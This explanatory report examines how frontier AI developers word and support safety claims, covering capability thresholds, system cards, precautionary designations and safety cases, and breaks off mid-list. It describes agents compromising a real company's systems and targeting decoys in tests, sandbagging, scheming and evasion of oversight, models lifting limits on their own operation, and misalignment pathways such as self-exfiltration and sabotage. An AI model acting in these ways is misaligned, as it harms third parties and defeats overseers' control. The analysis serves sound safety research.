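# Frontier AI safety claims: what they assert and how they are checked

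## Frontier models, danger thresholds and the documents that report on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a court ruling and plan a laboratory experiment, because its developer trained it on a vast range of material rather than for one job. Models lose the label as better ones arrive. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a recent frontier model.

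Developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not choose its abilities one by one. Some of those abilities are unwelcome. For example, a model that gets better at finding software bugs also gets better at finding those a thief could use. So when a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes its judgement of how dangerous the model is and why releasing it is acceptable despite the danger.

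### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

Anyone can use a released model and watch what it does, but the developer also has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the training records, logs of how its own staff use the model, and versions with the safeguards switched off. It can also test the model before the public has access. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra, an unreleased model the public could not test, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems on its own. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments.

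Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes access that began about three weeks before release and included an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards. SecureBio also tested an early variant whose outer filters OpenAI had disabled. That variant rarely refused to help on a benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Someone using the finished product with all its filters on would have seen only refusals and could not have noticed the weakness behind the filters.

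METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, found GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, harder to assess. It tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. After discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, METR (2026) estimated 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider the figure robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

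### What the companies worry about

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies and found that the dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some of the policies cover misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against the intentions of the people who built it or use it.

Much of the concern about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could help novices. A good deal of the science is already public, but a beginner lacks an expert who can explain why an experiment failed, and a capable model might fill that gap. The concern about cyberattacks is that a model could find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, cheaply and in bulk. Defenders want the same ability, so a company cannot simply remove it.

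Automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers, harms nobody directly, but it could produce new abilities faster than anyone can test for them or build protections. One of OpenAI's markers for its top level of concern is an advance of one model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

AI models can behave in misaligned ways without a malicious user. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, while running a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI afterwards built a simulation with decoy targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

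The lists of covered risks differ from company to company. In METR's comparison, Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. The harms these policies address are very large. OpenAI reserves its main framework for "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework excludes ordinary fraud and bad medical advice, which OpenAI handles elsewhere.

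### How a safety framework works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company says it needs stronger protections. A safety framework is the company's standing policy, which sets out its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. A framework's basic design has three parts: a description of the ability, a way of testing for it, and protections that follow if the model has it.

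OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of cyberattack capability. A model is at "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit hackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is at "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

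Testing a model on a real power grid would be too dangerous, so OpenAI uses safer tasks as stand-ins. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It then looks at slower and more expensive evidence, such as experts trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, describes the verdict as a "holistic judgment", so the scores alone do not settle it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

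If the model reaches the High threshold for cyberattack, OpenAI's policy requires security controls against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. If it reaches Critical, the policy also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

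The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. Each condition needs its own kind of evidence.

METR introduced the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. California and the European Union have since built frameworks of this kind into their rules, giving the once voluntary promises some legal force. Companies have kept revising their policies. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February, describing what it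 had learned about the benefits and shortcomings of earlier versions, and reached version 3.4 within five months.

That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. For the other three large developers, METR's survey of December 2025 lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

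These policies appear to bind companies less than their length suggests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to judging a young industry by the standards of older ones. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promised. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

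### The documents and when they appear

Developers publish a system card with a model to report their tests, safeguards and risk judgements for that release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, September 3, is typical in its range. It covers training data, the model's use inside OpenAI, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), health advice, hallucinations, alignment, and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It includes results from outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The ratings against the Preparedness thresholds come late, in chapter ten.

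A card can change after it is published. Within four weeks of release, OpenAI corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted and added appendices on related products. It also expanded its discussion of the alignment tests, including the decoy experiment, to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how much risk its models pose together, including models it has not released. Anthropic made these reports a central part of its policy in version 3.0, which set rules on their scope, timing, contents, redactions and review by outsiders, and it planned to publish one every three to six months. Risk reports address a gap left by system cards, which are published when a product is released. A powerful model that a company uses only internally may never get a system card, yet it can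 still be stolen or misbehave.

The legally required framework document describes how the company manages risk on an ongoing basis, and its publication need not coincide with a model release. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. The document explains how OpenAI identifies and rates risks, when it accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, how it responds to incidents, and which of its legal entities is responsible for what. OpenAI promises to reassess it at least once a year. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two frameworks with different thresholds. The legally required one covers the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below the thousands of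 deaths in the Preparedness Framework. The meaning of "catastrophic" or "severe" in an OpenAI document therefore depends on which framework the document is using.

### Four kinds of claim

Across all this paper, companies make four kinds of claim about danger.

The simplest safety claim is the below-threshold claim, a published statement that a model has not reached a given capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes one about the three models in that family: "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." If the statement is right, the protections tied to that threshold do not apply. The claim's reliability depends on whether the tests would have detected the capability if a model had it.

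When a company cannot show that a model is below a danger threshold, it may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as above the threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra on August 7, 2026, when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. A precautionary designation commits a company to protections without committing it to a finding about what the model can do.

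By September 1, OpenAI had found that Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system using previously unknown flaws, and it said outright that the model met the Critical threshold. It also said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is an adequacy claim, a published statement that safeguards reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level. To support it, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards work, rather than that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but other layers of protection still have to catch about one request in twelve.

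A single card can contain several of these. In November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gave OpenAI credit for admitting this, but did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when it mattered most.

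The last kind of claim is about the overall level of risk, which companies tend to describe with an adjective. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. Such a claim can cover what the model can do, what it is inclined to do, and what would stop it. Of the four kinds of claim, this is the closest to what an outsider wants to know, but it is also the hardest to check, because "low" has no agreed scale. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they were willing to tolerate.

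## What the wording of a safety claim commits its author to

The word "low" is obviously vague, but the meaning of the rest of a safety claim can also depend on a footnote or another document, even though it usually looks more precise. For example, the claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon might mean that it cannot help a student copy a known weapon, or that it cannot help a well-funded laboratory invent a new one. A model could easily help with one and not the other. A reader can find out what a claim covers by asking seven questions.

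1. Which version of the model does the claim describe, and with which safeguards? Companies often test a version that answers everything and release one that refuses.
2. What ability does the claim deny? Designing a pathogen, growing it and spreading it are different abilities. Chemistry and biology differ too, though OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both.
3. Who is supposed to be misusing the model? It could be a beginner, an expert or a team with a budget.
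4. What is the comparison? A model's help counts only if it goes beyond what people could get from textbooks, the internet, an expert or older AI.
5. What date does the claim cover? People find better ways to use a model after its release, so OpenAI treats a one-time test of ability as a lower bound.
6. How confident is the company, and does it give a number?
7. If the evidence is unclear, does the company count the model as above the threshold or below it? This is the burden of proof, and companies rarely spell it out.

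### One sentence, read closely

In the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic judges that the model has "CB-1" capabilities but falls short of "CB-2", and adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." CB stands for chemical and biological. CB-1 is about known weapons and CB-2 is about new ones.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. The claim is about what the shared model can do, so readers cannot infer from it how much help a Fable user could get.

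It is harder to tell which version was tested. Anthropic writes that it ran all these evaluations on the final snapshot (saved version) of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that it used several snapshots. The experts who probed the model mostly worked with an earlier one, from which Anthropic had removed the harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic considers that snapshot representative, but suspects that it shows some scientific weaknesses more strongly than the final model does. Those weaknesses are the main reason for the CB-2 verdict, and Anthropic acknowledges that the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence.

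Readers must consult Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for the ability, the user and the comparison. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. The card's summary shortens this to helping someone "synthesize a known weapon", which leaves out deployment.

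CB-2 assumes a much stronger user, and its footnotes supply much of the definition. The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, this team could design and deploy a new weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. In a world with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a small number (something like hundreds) of world-leading specialists to do so.

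The capability verdict dates from the September release. To explain why its safeguards keep the risk from known weapons low, Anthropic refers readers to its August Risk Report, which covers its models as of July 15.

The summary's "some uncertainty" covers two different judgements. In the body of the card, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having passed. So the summary's "has" is a precautionary designation. For CB-2, Anthropic resolves the doubt the other way and has "determined" that the model does not cross the threshold.

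Anthropic partly makes up for this in practice. It gave the new model the wider limits on dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons) that it had introduced for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, does not have these limits. Anthropic's policy for a CB-2 model is to extend protections to more kinds of use, so the new model already has something close to the CB-2 safeguards without the CB-2 label.

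The CB-1 half of the claim would be false if beginners got little help from the model. The main effect of that error would be that legitimate researchers lose some access. The CB-2 half would be false if a team of the kind described could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, all the way from design to deployment. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so Anthropic bases its argument on the model's weaknesses: it rarely produces new ideas, goes along with weak plans, sometimes misreports what published studies found, and presents guesses in laboratory protocols as firm figures.

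A better way of using the model could undermine this argument long before anyone built a weapon. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools only partly fix the faults. The evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim comes from a harmless exercise in which biologists worked with AI experts to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant-disease specialists from those of teams with general microbiologists. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely closed the gap in expertise, though the specialists kept a modest edge. This result bears directly on the claim but does not refute it, because there were only five teams and an ordinary specialist is much easier to replace than a world-leading one.

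Even if the claim is true, a model below CB-2 could speed up an expert's work, solve one hard step of a weapons project, or help design a new weapon less destructive than COVID-19. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 30% chance that the claim is wrong, which is a big difference when the weapon could do harm on the scale of a pandemic.

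### The same model against three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's two levels for biological and chemical weapons sound much like Anthropic's. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a single level for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model makes possible | Comparison in the definition |
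|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a potentially catastrophic weapon | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
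| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the production of a regulated or new biological one by itself | None |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios | None |

OpenAI would have to rate a model Critical if it could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated virus from start to finish without human help. The same model would not reach CB-2, because the virus is not new.

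A model might let a leading virologist design a pathogen that the virologist could not have designed alone. That model would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires only that the model enable an expert, but not Anthropic's definition of CB-2, because the project still needs the virologist. The lower levels can also classify a model differently. If a beginner could use a model to make a known agent but not to spread it, the model would be High for OpenAI and below CB-1 for Anthropic.

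A model useful only to rich, well-staffed teams could cross CB-2 but stay below Google DeepMind's threshold, which is written for actors with fewer resources. Whether it would depends on the upper limit of "medium" resources.

The baseline year also matters. People already had capable chatbots by the end of 2023, so a comparison with 2023 leaves out some AI help that a comparison with 2021 would count. A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to pause development, as it does for cyberattacks, whereas at CB-2 Anthropic plans to widen its protections and share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. If both companies announced that a model was "below our highest biological threshold", they would be denying different abilities and avoiding different obligations.

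### "No evidence", "ruled out" and "cannot rule out"

A company that writes "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is describing a search, and the claim is only as strong as that search. Anthropic makes this kind of claim about safeguards when it writes that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "We ruled out that the model can do this" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the tests would very probably have revealed the ability if the model had it.

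A company can truthfully report that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability without having come close to ruling the ability out. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and they run a test that detects it 60% of the time when it is there and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%, because the test misses the ability 40% of the time when it is there. If the test instead detects the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.2%, which is much closer to ruling it out.

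A high score does not prove that a model has reached a danger threshold. In its governance framework, OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it. These tests measure something necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability. A model that cannot plan on paper how to obtain a virus probably cannot guide a beginner through obtaining one, but a model that plans well may or may not be able to. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic had set a mark of 0.80. From these scores and other evidence, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" CB-1.

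As models master the easier tests, companies can no longer justify saying that an ability is "ruled out" and can say only "we cannot rule it out". That wording gives no probability. It applies both to a model that passes the easier tests but almost certainly lacks the ability and to one that probably has it. In February 2026 Anthropic described the same difficulty with an earlier threshold for automated AI research, where a confident answer was coming to depend on more subjective judgements than the company liked.

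How a company treats an unclear result depends on where it places the burden of proof, which can shift within a single document. In the September card, Anthropic counts doubt about CB-1 against the model. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Those are fair reasons to discount the test as evidence that the model is above the threshold, but they are not evidence that it is below.

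### Designating a model as a precaution

Anthropic first used a precautionary designation to resolve this kind of doubt in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then called CBRN-3. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters on weapons-related conversations and stronger security against theft. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the case that the safeguards met the company's own standard.

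In July 2025, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High for biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since written this practice into its governance framework, which allows the designation without direct evidence that a model has reached a threshold.

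How long a designation stays provisional depends on the subject. OpenAI gave Astra a provisional cyber designation in August 2026, and a definite finding replaced it less than four weeks later. Anthropic was still treating models "conservatively" as CB-1 sixteen months after Opus 4. Testers can have a model attack a hardened browser on an isolated machine and see whether it breaks in, but they cannot let a beginner try to make and release a pathogen.

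Precaution has drawbacks. The filters hinder biologists doing legitimate work, and Anthropic runs a verification programme to relax them for some. The public may also learn less, since Anthropic writes that, once the relevant protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Each new model can then keep the previous model's designation, as Mythos 5.1 did, without anyone establishing whether or when the models gained the ability.

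The AI news site gentic.news sees the opposite bias at CB-2, where measurement gaps make "not crossed" the easier verdict. It suggests intermediate warning levels. Anthropic's extra limits on Mythos 5 and 5.1 work a little like such a level, but they have no defined trigger, so outsiders cannot predict when Anthropic will apply or lift them.

### When the threshold moves

Anthropic described its higher biological threshold in three ways within fourteen months. In March 2025, the threshold was a model's ability to substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026, it was the ability to "significantly help" threat actors (such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing) make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Version 3.3 of the policy, effective May 26, 2026, introduced the current test, which is whether a model can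 substitute for scarce experts.

Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic printed the last two wordings side by side. It called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and expected its past arguments that models were below the old threshold to hold for the new one too. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic writes that it "revises" the threshold to better track the threat it is worried about.

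In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the word "revision" for the change but rejected "clarification". He argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. A lack of top specialists is only one of many barriers to a new weapon, he argued, and a model that lowered the others would no longer meet the threshold. He also doubted that a project needs such specialists, since a well-funded state might manage with second-tier virologists. Nor was he convinced that the model has to cover the whole process.

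"Strictly" goes slightly too far. The old wording required weapons far worse than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons comparable to it, which makes that part of the threshold easier to reach. But Mowshowitz is right about the kind of help that counts, and this is probably the larger change. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic admits uncertainty about how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. That uncertainty bears directly on whether the model significantly helps an expert-backed team, which matters under the April wording, but it hardly matters under the May wording, because a team that already has its experts does not need a substitute for them.

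There is a reasonable case for the change. Any good research assistant significantly helps a biologist, so the old wording could have covered every useful model, dangerous or not. If a few hundred people really are the bottleneck, a threshold based on replacing them is a better measure of danger. But Anthropic's assurance that its old arguments still work applies only to models that were below the old threshold. It does not cover the case critics worry about, a future model that would have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one.

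Mowshowitz returned to the subject in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect the company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model stayed technically below it but was obviously risky. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good release decisions. But he objects that a commitment of the form "if this happens, we will do that" is supposed to hold even when the company has come to think that a particular case should not count, and a company in a hurry to release a model will find it easy to persuade itself of that.

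He wants a much higher bar for changing thresholds, especially when a company makes the change with a particular event approaching. He would still allow changes because, he points out, companies that could never loosen a rule would never dare to write a strict one. Anthropic has come close to changing a threshold just before such an event. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That may well be correct, but the company reached this view just as the standard was about to bind it for the first time.

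The timing of the CB-2 change does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to let a model pass. Mowshowitz did not believe that Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one, but he asked Anthropic to say so openly if a model ever did. For Mythos 5.1, which is stronger in biology, Anthropic gave its verdict only under the new wording.

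## Building the argument from evidence to claim

Anthropic bases its verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 on a list of the model's weaknesses. A reader can accept every item on that list and still wonder whether a model with those weaknesses could replace a rare expert. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making often have to argue from test results that a system is safe. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now write safety cases too.

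### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is structured like a tree. The top claim is the one the company wants to make, for example that a model cannot guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The smaller claims beneath it would together make it true. Each of those may divide again, until the branches end in evidence people can inspect, such as a test score or a log. The arguments are the reasons for thinking that the lower claims, if true, establish the one above.

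Suppose the model scores badly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The score supports the top claim only if the test covers the steps at which beginners fail, the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and users will not soon find a better way to prompt it. A company can publish the score in one line, but supporting these three conditions takes much more work, and a short summary can easily leave them out.

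A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the tree. Seeing a beginner succeed with the model's help would refute the top claim. Signs of sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, would discredit the score. A defeater can also show that the score doesn't support the claim, even if both are correct, as when a written test omits the manual work.

People writing a safety case should look for defeaters themselves. They then have to answer each one, or admit it as a remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable. Small doubts add up. If the top claim needs five lower claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about 77%.

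### Four arguments and how they fail

The most direct argument is that the model cannot do the harmful thing, in which case it hardly matters who uses it or what it is inclined to do. Below-threshold claims take this form. They fail when the tests miss an ability, or when a safe stand-in task turns out to require something different from the dangerous one. They also go out of date, because developers are always trying to make models more capable.

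When a model is capable of causing harm, a company can argue that safeguards prevent it from doing so. Filters, monitoring and access limits may restrain a malicious user, or the model itself if it acts against its developer's wishes. A single reliable jailbreak or a system that nobody thought to monitor can invalidate this argument.

A company might also argue that its model can be trusted not to cause harm, even if it were able to and nothing prevented it. This is very hard to support with behavioural tests, since a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only when observed can give the same answers. Knowing how the developer trained the model and examining its internal workings both help, but neither is conclusive yet.

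The easiest argument to make is that the new model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. This is often reasonable, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new model. The argument also fails if the two models differ in a way nobody measured, or if people use the new one for riskier work.

### Opus 5.5 and the argument by comparison

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and relied heavily on comparing the two models. In the system card, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

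The point about weaknesses supports the verdict better than the point about a modest difference. If Opus 5.5 has the same faults that stopped Mythos 5.1 from replacing an expert, the original reason for the verdict still applies, although the claim covers only "several" faults and others may have improved. The modest difference supports the verdict only if Mythos 5.1 was further from the threshold than the two models are from each other, and Anthropic held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives the new verdict without repeating that caveat.

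Comparisons of this kind can also miss gradual change. If each model is 10% more capable than its predecessor, and the company compares it only with that predecessor, every increase looks modest, yet capability nearly doubles after seven releases. To catch the cumulative increase, a company can also compare each new model with a fixed reference point.

Two models can have similar abilities and still behave differently. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra production safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5's risk of catastrophic misalignment "low" and refers to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which predates the model's release. This is another argument by comparison, because Anthropic is applying reasoning about older models to a newer one.

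Anthropic adds that the results of external testing were consistent with its own verdict on automated AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR says it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policy, and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. In a safety case, METR's findings would therefore sit low in the tree, as evidence for one claim about research ability.

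### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme harmfully

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for a frontier model. It concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, could not cause severe harm by scheming, so they did not have to show that it had no inclination to do so, which would have been harder.

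The argument has two premises. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth means reasoning about oversight and getting around it. Situational awareness means the model understands what it is and how it is being run, and uses that knowledge. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

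DeepMind used an analogy with employees to argue that a model would need stealth. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do the same.

DeepMind supported the premise about Gemini with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The awareness tests checked, among other things, whether a model would notice and lift limits on its own operation. DeepMind found no concerning level of either ability in any frontier model it tested, and released the tests for others to use.

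The case holds if the model lacks either of the two abilities, which makes it more robust, at least in theory. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed top-level stealth and a 20% chance that they missed situational awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 2%. But a model that deliberately did badly could fail both sets of tests. In the worst case, the tests miss situational awareness whenever they miss stealth, and the chance rises to 10%.

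### What an outside review found missing

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering. The method requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe, to offset the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for support for their conclusion.

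The reviewers found three terms in the safety case unclear. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A model with access to Android's code could do much more damage than one that answers researchers' questions, so test results that are good enough for the research setting might not be good enough for the other.

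The reviewers criticised the premise about stealth. DeepMind had labelled its support for the strength of human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing the analogy with employees. They offered two counterexamples in which software caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

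The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate, covert action. But CrowdStrike alone weakens the premise. If one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause billions of dollars of harm within hours, a misaligned model might need only one opportunity rather than a long campaign of concealment.

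On the premise about Gemini, the reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to DeepMind's conclusion that it lacks the stealth it would need in real use. They judged the evidence on situational awareness the same way. They also noted that the awareness tests were narrow, that the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested, and that DeepMind had not proved that the model was trying its best, which is very hard to prove.

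DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate how much risk those defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to state what would make the case expire. This matters more for AI than for most machines. The case depends on the model lacking situational awareness, but that ability makes a model more useful, so its developer is actively trying to increase it.

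The review is somewhat unfair because Barrett and colleagues judged a research paper by the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one. They praised the case's clarity and described its gaps as typical of the field. Even so, a company relying on this argument would have to fix the premise that a model needs stealth to do severe harm, because better tests of Gemini would not help if that premise is false.

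### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report combines several kinds of argument. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable. The section addresses the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems might, on its own initiative, tamper with them or with people's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

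Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could do poor work on safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or in training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

The eight numbered claims are:

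1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
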